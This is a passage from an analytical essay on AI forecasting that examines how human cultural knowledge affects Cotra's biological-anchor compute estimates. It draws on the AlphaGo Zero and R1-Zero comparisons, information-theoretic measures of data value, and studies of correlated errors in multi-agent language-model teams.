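
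### Where a correction for culture belongs

Whether the lifetime anchor needs correcting depends on what the AI gets for free.

If developers train a model on what people have written, the comparison with a human lifetime is already fairly even. The 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime is the computation of a brain that went to school and read books, so it includes learning algebra but not inventing it. The same is true of the computation used to train a model on algebra textbooks. The correction is then close to a factor of one. It may be somewhat more, because people also learn by practice and by being corrected in person, which writing captures poorly.

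An AI needs far more compute if it has to work out human knowledge for itself. The table uses the totals from converting human work into FLOP.

| What the AI has to rediscover | FLOP | Multiple of one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem, at 100,000 person-years | 7 × 10^26 | 700 |
| A century of work by today's number of researchers | 7 × 10^30 | 7 million |
| A thousandth of all human thought | 6 × 10^31 | 60 million |
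| All human thought | 6 × 10^34 | 60 billion |

The estimate in the last row is nearly eleven orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor. It is a loose upper bound on the human thinking involved and does not include the experiments.

Hardly anyone plans to train an AI this way, but Cotra describes a similar method as one form that long-horizon training could take. Many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world, in episodes lasting several years of subjective time. The hope is that competition would select for general intelligence, as it may have done among our ancestors. OpenAI had tried the idea on a very small scale with teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek, and the agents developed strategies that nobody had taught them. Getting from hide-and-seek to calculus this way would require enough computation to recreate at least part of the knowledge that humans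 inherit from earlier generations.

Even the full correction would have a limited effect on Cotra's overall forecast. The computation in all human thought is about twice the medium-horizon anchor, so the correction would move the lifetime anchor into the middle of the range her report already covers. The lifetime anchor also has only 5 percent of the weight in the forecast. Adding the same amount of computation to the evolution anchor would raise it by less than a millionth. The neural network anchors extrapolate from existing models, many of which learned from human text and images, so they already reflect some inherited knowledge.

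If a forecaster instead wants to know when AI could match the output of a whole society, the correction applies to the cost of running the AI, because training is a one-off cost however many copies run afterwards. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explains that the forecast concerns the cost of training a single model, which people would then copy and use everywhere.

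Suppose someone wants to match the world's 10 million researchers for a working year, with one copy of the model per researcher. At Cotra's 10^16 FLOP per second, the copies would use about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. If training takes 10^27 FLOP, as the lifetime anchor estimates, that is 700 times the training compute, and the project is limited by how many copies it can run. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, it is about 1/40,000 of the training compute, and anyone with enough compute to train the model would have far more than they need to run the copies. The figure of 10 million copies assumes they would work together as well as people do.

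Actual systems learn some things from people and rediscover others. Developers train a model on human text and then let it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it finds some methods by itself. The correction should therefore cover only what the text leaves out.

### Pope's argument for a one-off jump

Culture also comes up in arguments about how suddenly AI might improve. Human technology took off in a tiny fraction of the time the brain took to evolve. Some researchers expect a similar leap during AI training, which they call a sharp left turn. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

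1. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it. Lasting improvement has to come through the genes, which natural selection adjusts about once a generation.
2. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.
3. If culture passes on even 1 in 10,000 of those, more than 100,000 survive for each genetic update. Culture therefore improves people roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does.

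On this view, each animal's learning involved a billion times more optimization than its genes did, but that learning was lost when the animal died. Progress became much faster once humans could pass some of their learning on.

AI developers are much less wasteful because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. They do start again with each new model, but each run is so much bigger than the last that reusing the old ones would gain little. If every model takes ten times the computation of its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only 11 percent as much as the new one. Pope concludes that forecasters should stop citing human evolution as evidence about the speed of AI progress.

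Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress by other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out the training data that would help them most. Both resemble culture, in that each generation builds on the output of the last, but Pope expects a smaller jump from either.

The figure of 100,000 is much less certain than the reasoning around it. It rests on the assumption that one update in a brain is worth about as much as one generation of natural selection, and nobody has measured either. If culture kept only one update in a billion, its advantage would almost vanish. A 100,000-fold advantage is also hard to reconcile with how late farming began, since our species appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. Small, scattered populations could explain the delay, as in Henrich's model, but then the speed of culture depends on population size and how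 connected people are as much as on the brain's rate of learning.

### Kulveit's objections

In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputes the biology. Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another monkey do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity to copy their parents, so he finds it odd that they didn't pass on more learning if doing so would have helped them so much.

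Pope replied that these channels are full in other species. Each generation of monkeys gets the same head start from its parents. Humans are the only species in which the amount passed on keeps growing, and so the only one in which the brain's fast learning affects the rate of progress. Kulveit answered that mirror neurons are evidence against the channels being full. More probably, learning more from its parents wasn't worth it for a monkey.

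The two also disagree about what culture is. Pope treats it as more and better data, while Kulveit suggests that it may be a second kind of evolution, which began when ideas started to spread to more than one new person on average and then led to fire, symbolic language and trade. Language in particular looks more like a software upgrade than added bandwidth, much as a modem sends far more information over an old telephone line than a voice call does. To show how abrupt such a change could be, Kulveit imagines a 128-bit magic spell that gives a large advantage to anyone who can repeat it. Our ancestors could have been able to copy the spell for a million years without benefiting from it until someone discovered the words.

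Nobody knows whether the origin of culture was like that. Present-day differences between humans and chimpanzees don't settle it, because humans have evolved for thousands of generations in a world already shaped by culture. Kulveit compares them to the many differences between chihuahuas and wolves, which didn't cause domestication.

Pope seems right that AI training won't repeat the jump that comes from inheriting human culture, since language models start with that culture. But the stronger claim, that we can learn nothing about sudden jumps from evolution, holds only if we know what caused the human jump, and Kulveit's uncertainty about the cause is enough to reject that claim.

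Kulveit also doubts that AI training has so little waste to recover. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4 in one conversation, but the model would not retain it for the next. This closely resembles Pope's animals, whose learning dies with them. The size of the jump from fixing this would depend on how much computation goes into learning that the system then discards. To match Pope's account of human history, that computation would have to be around a billion times the computation behind the learning that developers keep.

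Some people accept that culture explains much of human ability but still expect a sudden jump in AI ability. They think today's AI designs lack something that human brains have, and that a system that had it could read everything people have written and skip centuries of cultural evolution. This is a fair point about how large a jump might be, but the claim that something is missing needs separate evidence.

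### Chimpanzees, humans and simple changes

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but only humans have been to the Moon. Some forecasters infer that a modest increase in an AI's size could bring an equally large jump in its abilities.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report, responds in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, which overlap only slightly with the skills that help a chimpanzee survive. So it wouldn't be surprising if a simple change made chimpanzees much better at these activities, because evolution had never selected for it. AI developers look for usefulness at every stage, so they should find such changes early and see more gradual progress.

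A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)…* grants that the simple changes must have existed, since humans did evolve. This matters for AI forecasts if developers would miss similar ones. They may have missed at least one for a while, since letting a model reason at length before it answers is a simple idea but brought a visible acceleration only around 2024. Even so, it sped up improvement without producing a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

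*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that the human leap can't happen twice. On this view, going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology was a bigger step than any later refinement of biology could be. Vinding credits the economist Robin Hanson with essentially the same point, that acquiring concepts at all is a step from zero to one.

This is a good reason not to expect another leap of the same kind, but a weaker reason to expect only small gains, because new concepts such as numerals and algebra kept making a great difference long after people had their first concepts. A machine could also become very powerful by using familiar ideas much faster than people can.

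### How the forecast has fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, attributes Cotra's late dates mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's 2023 update to it forecast that effective computation, which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, according to a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data.

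Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Cotra had assumed algorithms would improve by only about 30 percent a year. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 in the threefold gap between forecast and outcome, and faster growth in computation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

Cotra had said that algorithms were the least researched part of the forecast. The main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace for transformative AI, because researchers can't test their ideas directly on a system that doesn't exist yet. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition had become easy. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

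The growth rates also convert a correction for culture into years of delay. Every tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast by 1.8 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and by about one year if it is 10.7-fold. Adding the full eleven orders of magnitude to an anchor would delay the forecast by about 20 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one, or longer if growth slowed. Cotra's dates already look too late, and this correction would have made them later, which is some evidence against treating the AI systems of the 2020s as if they had to rediscover human knowledge.

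Alexander thinks the anchors themselves held up reasonably well. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change the forecast.

Critics have replied that cancelling out is no defence, because a method that produces an anchor made almost entirely of worms should also be distrusted in the middle of its range. They side with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who rejected the approach at the time and expected AI much sooner. In his earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander reports that Yudkowsky offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky also expected some new method to upset the calculation. The critics say this happened when developers began to use more computation to answer each question. GPT-5 probably took only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier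 generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Alexander thinks the change is too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky predicted.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* credits the commenter David Schneider-Joseph with another criticism, about how far Cotra expected AI to lag behind the brain. Cotra based that estimate on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the AI of 2020. The same objection applies to part of the thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor, and it seems to me a more serious problem than the worms.

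### The anchors and the training runs of 2026

The anchors are estimates of how much computation is enough for transformative AI, so arguments about growth rates don't test them. Comparing the anchors with recent training runs gives a partial test, because an anchor starts to look too low once developers have used more computation than that without producing transformative AI.

Developers seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, so a figure for 2026 has to be extrapolated. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year for six years gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though the true figure could be several times higher. GPT-4.5, from 2025, probably took more than 10^26. But Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so it is fairer to compare them with effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms. That grows 10.7-fold a year, which gives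 about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP for 2026.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Effective computation of a large 2026 run, relative to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One brain to age 32, unadjusted | 10^24 | 150,000 times |
| Lifetime, after both adjustments | 10^28 | 15 times |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 1/70 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 1/20,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 1/200,000 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 1/700 million |
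| Evolution | 10^41 | 1/700 billion |

Developers have passed the lifetime anchor, even with its adjustments, but AI has not yet changed the world economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5 percent, and that caution looks justified. If effective computation kept growing at the same rate, the largest training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor in about two years and the medium-horizon anchor in about five.

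The medium-horizon anchor may be too high. Citing measurements by the evaluator METR, Alexander wrote in 2026 that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. Tasks that take hours fall within Cotra's medium range, and the systems were doing them with a tiny fraction of the computation the anchor implies. The comparison is imperfect because the length of a task differs from the length of a training example, and transformative AI would have to do more than finish tasks of that length.

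Still, Cotra had suggested that it could happen through demonstrations and feedback from people, which can stand in for long experience, and through skills learned on short tasks, which can carry over to longer ones. To the extent that human examples are responsible, inherited knowledge affects the forecast mainly by shortening the horizon. The long-horizon and short-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, so a shorter horizon could lower the requirement far more than any plausible correction to the lifetime anchor would raise it for a model trained on human text.

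## Training data as work inherited from human society

A language model that trains on algebra textbooks doesn't have to invent algebra, so the lifetime anchor needs little correction for such a model. It is harder to estimate how much work the textbooks save. Counting their words doesn't help, because a page of gossip can have as many words as a page of algebra but save much less work.

### The work a message saves

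The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, counts the bits (yes-or-no answers) in a message that its receiver could not have predicted. By this measure, a useless record of 1,000 coin tosses contains 1,000 bits, while a useful table of the planets' positions over the next century contains almost none for an astronomer who knows their present positions and the laws of motion, because these determine every entry.

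In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that fits this intuition better. He valued a message by the work that its sender probably did and its receiver need not repeat. The table saves the astronomer a long calculation. A proof is a more extreme case. Anyone who knows the axioms and the theorem could in principle find the proof by following a page of instructions for checking every possible string of symbols in order, but the search might take longer than the remaining life of the Sun.

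Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls this quantity logical depth and defines it by imagining a computer that runs programs typed at random:

1. P(x) is the probability that the computer prints x and stops.
2. P_t(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps.
3. x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if P_t(x) / P(x) is less than 2^−b.

With b = 20, quick programs account for less than a millionth of the probability of producing x, so x almost certainly came from a long computation. A random string is shallow because a program can contain the string and print it. A million zeros are shallow too, because a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the only known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that they are deep.

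Depth is closer to the work needed to reproduce something than to the work that originally went into it, because it ignores effort that a shorter route would avoid. For example, an old rock isn't deep if a computer could quickly simulate its ageing.

Depth also leaves out knowledge that nobody can calculate. The Cuna knew which plants in their forest were poisonous, and Strain's men could not have worked that out by reasoning alone. A list of those plants has little depth but a lot of Shannon information. Human writing contains this kind of knowledge as well as the kind that can be calculated, so a learner without the text would need both experiments and computation to replace it.

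No general procedure can calculate an object's logical depth. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) proposes a related measure that is easier to calculate. It fixes a set of known premises and counts the levels of inference between them and a result. Under certain assumptions, this count is proportional to logical depth given those premises. Stating the premises is an improvement because it specifies which knowledge someone rediscovering the result may keep. But counting the levels in a known derivation can greatly understate the work needed to find it.

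The search itself is the subject of a theorem by Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They consider problems where a checker can recognise a correct answer, so that blind search always succeeds eventually. Past data can then only save time, and the most it can save follows a simple rule:

log₂(speed-up) = bits of information the data share with the solution

Ten shared bits can make the search about 1,000 times faster, and 40 bits about a trillion times. One sentence pointing to the right method could therefore help more than a library on other subjects. For example, the link that mathematicians found in the 1980s between Fermat's Last Theorem and elliptic curves takes one line to state, and it gave Wiles the approach he pursued for seven years. But these speed-ups are relative to blind search, which no mathematician uses, so they greatly exaggerate how much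 work the data would save a competent person.

### What a limited learner can get from data

Shannon's measure and the length of the shortest program both give puzzling results for Go and chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the learning method take few bits to describe, so by either measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it ended up with megabytes of learned numbers and played better than any human.

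Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve the puzzle by limiting the learner's computation. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help

The first term of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The second term is what still looks random to that learner. A learner with unlimited time could work out good chess from the rules whenever it needed to, but one with limited time has to store openings and tactics, which count as structure.

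To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train a neural network and track its prediction error. A large, sustained fall means the network is learning a lot of structure. They tested this on rows of black and white cells that change according to fixed rules, using three rules that are about equally short. The network learned the first rule's patterns almost at once and never learned to predict the second's. It kept improving slowly on the third's, which therefore had the highest epiplexity.

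Among natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. This ranking may help explain why training on text gives models such broad abilities. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact colour of each pixel.

Epiplexity measures how much a learner takes from data, not how much work people did to produce them. A short proof that took a century to find might add very little epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues also warn that a learner can absorb a lot of structure that doesn't help with a particular task.

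### What writing keeps and loses

Writing preserves results best. It also preserves methods that people can state as steps, such as long division or a recipe for steel, and some of the reasoning behind them. Computer code is an unusually complete record of a method, because the text of a program is the method itself.

Researchers never publish most of their failed attempts. A published proof gives the approach that worked and omits the months its author spent on others, so readers don't learn which tempting approaches to avoid. This makes the text more efficient for someone who only wants the result, but someone learning to do research doesn't see most of what a researcher does all day.

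Practical skill is even harder to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded using written sources alone, and that the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The trainee toolmakers had the same trouble learning how hard to strike a stone.

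Guilbeault and colleagues discuss evidence that researchers can compare everyday concepts across cultures more accurately if they look at the pictures people produce as well as the words they use. Their review also describes a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't connect its words to the world. This objection applies only partly to models that train on images and act through tools, but they still lack most of what a craftsman learns by working with his hands.

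Estimates of how much human experience is missing from text depend on the counting method. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, gives a rough estimate of sensory input in tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. Its first figure, which started from every receptor in the eye, was about 32,000 trillion tokens by age 30. After commenters pointed out that the optic nerve carries far less than the eye receives, a revised figure for vision alone was 157 trillion. If sight resembles the images that Finzi and colleagues tested, even this smaller amount is mostly unpredictable detail, and the figure is a poor measure of how much a person learns by looking.

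The length of a text is an equally poor guide to the work behind it. The two papers that prove Fermat's Last Theorem run to about 130 pages, or perhaps 65,000 tokens. Wiles spent seven years on the proof, which comes to 13 minutes of thought per token. Someone typing a casual comment at 40 words a minute spends about 1.2 seconds per token, so Wiles spent roughly 600 times as long on each one. If the mathematics behind the proof took 100,000 person-years, the total is about a year and a half of working time per token, although that earlier work also produced its own papers.

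A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP to train on one token. Wiles's brain used about 8 × 10^17 FLOP for each token of the proof, more than a million times as much. The gap shows how much less computation it takes to learn a result than to find it. But it overstates the model's advantage, because a model trained only on the proof's 65,000 tokens would not understand the proof.

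### Go with and without human games

Another way to value human data is to train two systems for the same job, one with the data and one without, and see how much more computation the second needs to match the first. The best-documented pair is from the board game Go and is nearly a decade old.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, first learned to predict human moves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it trained on 30 million positions. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that these came from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself.

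Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it with random moves. Before each move it simulated 1,600 continuations, and training adjusted its neural network to predict the move this search selected and the eventual winner. A better network made the next search stronger. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0 in a match.

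Much of this improvement came from a better network design, so the fairer comparison is with an identical network that DeepMind trained on the human games. That network was stronger at first. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours, and the network trained on human games stopped improving after about 40. It remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, despite being the weaker player by then.

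The crossover gives a rough exchange rate:

1. At a steady pace, AlphaGo Zero would have played about 1.4 million games in 20 hours. By that point they had made it as strong as 160,000 human games had made its twin, so one human game was worth about nine of its own.
2. One evaluation by a network of this size takes about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP. With 1,600 evaluations per move and 200 moves per game, a game takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, and 1.4 million games take about 8 × 10^21.
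3. If each human game lasted an hour, the two players' brains performed about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^24 for all 160,000 games.

On these figures, the machine replaced the human games using about 1/150 of the computation that the players' brains did. The estimate for the brain is so uncertain that the ratio could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. The ratio also leaves out the years the players spent learning Go and the centuries of play before them. The estimate for the machine is more certain. The same method gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a later, 40-day run with a larger network. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, where AlphaGo Zero is one of the first two systems trained on more than 10^23 FLOP.

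The other was AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm but was first trained on human games. The table gives DeepMind's ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, to start with | 4,858 |
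| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | No | 5,185 |

Silver and colleagues suggest that human data may limit how well a system can perform. The plateau of the identical network supports this, since a system that only imitates people is unlikely to become much better than they are. Master is weaker evidence because it also used features that people had designed by hand, so its lower rating can't be attributed to the human games alone.

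AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professional Go players use, then came to prefer some that professionals had not known. It learned ladders only much later in its training, although human beginners meet this simple capturing pattern early. A machine can need much more work than a person to learn the same thing, so an estimate of the work needed to rediscover inherited knowledge may be wrong for a different kind of learner.

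AlphaGo Zero was given no human games of Go, but it still inherited human work. DeepMind gave it the rules, an exact scoring system and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its mirror image. Its network design came from research on image recognition.

Few tasks are better suited to learning without people than Go. A computer can apply the rules perfectly, play a full game in a minute or two and determine the winner with certainty. Playing against itself also gives it an equally strong opponent. A plant breeder has none of these advantages and must wait a season for each result.

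### Minecraft and mathematics

The video game Minecraft is harder to learn from nothing because rewards are rare. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. In 2022 OpenAI trained an agent to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video and then let it practise. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute attempts. An agent that practised without first seeing the videos made almost no progress.

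In 2023 researchers introduced Dreamer, an agent that learned to find diamonds from scratch, without the videos. It learned to predict what would happen next in the game and practised inside its own predictions. It used a single graphics processor (GPU), whereas OpenAI had used 720 of them for nine days just to learn from the videos. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Dreamer played an easier version in which blocks broke faster and one command could craft a tool, and it had to find a diamond but not make a pickaxe from it. Still, Dreamer's success showed that the earlier baseline of zero reflected the conditions of one experiment, as with the children who later solved the puzzle box alone.

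Language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 show what practice can add to learning from text. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, then put it through further stages of training. R1 scored 80 percent, and its writing was easier to read than that of R1-Zero, which tended to mix languages.

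The practice took about 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for the original model. So an extra 4 percent of computation more than quadrupled the score. The worked examples added at most another nine points, since some of R1's gain may have come from the extra stages.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, R1-Zero began with everything the original model had learned from human text. Nobody has published a version that began without it. R1-Zero's results therefore help estimate how much a few thousand examples contribute, but not how much work it would take to replace the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train the original model. The results also suggest that practice can restore something writing leaves out, because R1-Zero learned to check its work and abandon a bad approach, which published solutions seldom show.

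### How much human text is left

If human text saves so much work, running out of it could matter. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which uses figures for 2024, estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens (range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). Only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use, but a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

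The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in about four years, so Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median date of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The trend implies about 24 trillion tokens for 2025 and 58 trillion for 2026. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, some of it written by other models, so dataset sizes were still keeping up with the trend. Training a model efficiently on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 250 times the 2 × 10^26 estimated for a large run in 2026. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach that level somewhat later than the dataset trend suggests, around 2031, or a year or so sooner if the largest runs are already several times bigger than that estimate. The original range still looks reasonable.

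Using up the public text would not end progress. Developers can generate new text with models, learn from images and video, or find methods that need less data. Generated text can help in practice, even though old theorems of information theory seem to rule this out because processing data can't add information to it. The work on epiplexity explains that self-play and proof search create structure that a learner with limited computation could not have worked out for itself, just as a planetary table gives an astronomer results they could not have calculated alone.

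### A cultural technology or a learner from experience?

Researchers disagree about how large models use the human work they are trained on. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that these models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print or markets, which let people use what others have found out. On this view, asking whether a model is an intelligent agent is as mistaken as asking whether a library is one. Guilbeault and colleagues, including Evans, agree but add that the models are now changing the culture they were built to describe.

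David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, expect that inheritance to matter less over time. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that models are close to exhausting what human data can teach in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that further progress will come from agents that act, observe the results and learn from them. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by practising against a proof checker. They add that a system trained to imitate the thinkers of a few centuries ago would have inherited their mistaken physics, and could have corrected it only by testing predictions against the world.

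The cultural view explains well why models are strongest where people have written most. It does not explain as well how models reach results that no person had reached before. A partial explanation is that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a model can learn skills from human text that its writers did not use to produce it. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first, but a model that predicts the name before the detective gives it has to work out the crime from the clues.

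AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 are a harder test for both sides. In October, Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT that is faster than a well-known conjecture allowed. The algorithm was new, so a model that only passed on existing human work could not have supplied it. A defender of the cultural view could reply that print also led to new discoveries, though people made those after reading the books, whereas here the model also made the discovery.

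The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. A similar dispute followed the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents. These complaints, which would make little sense about AlphaGo Zero, suggest that the mathematical systems still depend heavily on ideas that people developed and wrote down.

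Silver and Sutton are right that practice can take a system beyond its human data, at least where a computer can check the answers, and Farrell and colleagues are right that these systems start from human work. Neither group can say how much that start contributes in mathematics, because nobody has published the experiment that would settle it, in which a prover begins with only the axioms and a checker and never reads any human mathematics. Even if such a prover succeeded, it might prove theorems that no mathematician cared about. The rules of Go define winning, but the axioms of mathematics don't determine which questions are worth asking, and people supplied the questions for the 2026 systems.

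## Whether groups of AI agents show the same gains

Some of the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 were large groups of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser. Counting each copy as one more worker and applying the human figures may underestimate the group's gains, because an agent can give another agent its whole working record word for word, while a human expert leaves most of it out. It may also overestimate them, because copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training, and so tend to get stuck in the same places.

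### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of problems. The formula for independent workers gives a 67 percent chance that at least one of five copies will solve a given problem. That is correct if every problem is equally hard for the model. But if the model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, adding copies doesn't raise the share solved above 20 percent.

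*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something close to the second case when models made rough numerical estimates. A model's answers to the same question varied independently around their average, so pooling many answers could remove the random variation but not the model's bias on that question. Adding other models helped little, because the average errors of two models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 when extreme cases were given less weight.

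Shared errors hurt voting most. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 voters were each right 80 percent of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

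Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, convert agreement into an effective team size:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective size of a team of N agents is the number of independent agents it is worth. It equals N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 to 1. With 30 agents and ρ = 0.5, the effective size is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. Thirty copies of a small model that debated their answers were worth between 1.2 and 1.8 independent ones. Mixing models from three developers raised the limit to between 1.8 and 2.9.

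These figures measure how varied the answers are, not how often the team succeeds. A team whose agents agree because they are all correct also has an effective size near 1. Results on hard arithmetic problems are better evidence. Debate raised accuracy from 10 percent to about 26 percent, but agents that simply reconsidered their own answers improved slightly more, so the gain came from reconsidering and not from discussion. Lorge and Solomon similarly suspected that discussion wasn't the source of the gain in Shaw's puzzle groups.

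### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team of ten agents uses roughly ten times as much computation as one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same total amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks. On average the teams did 0.3 percent worse, but results varied greatly between tasks.

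On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. One agent could follow regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst cut the success rate from 57 to 17 percent. Making a wall takes three short steps in a fixed order. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and then use part of its computing budget on messages.

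The gain in finance may partly reflect extra computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched budgets rather loosely, and that a single agent averaged 7.2 turns while a coordinated team averaged 27.7.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and a whole team the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required chaining several facts together. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 42 percent correctly on average, and five kinds of team scored between 33 and 39 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams almost matched the single agent.

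Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the material it was based on, so dividing up the reasoning can only lose information. But the argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the text it is given. When they replaced 70 percent of the text with random words, a team of agents working in sequence did better than the single agent.

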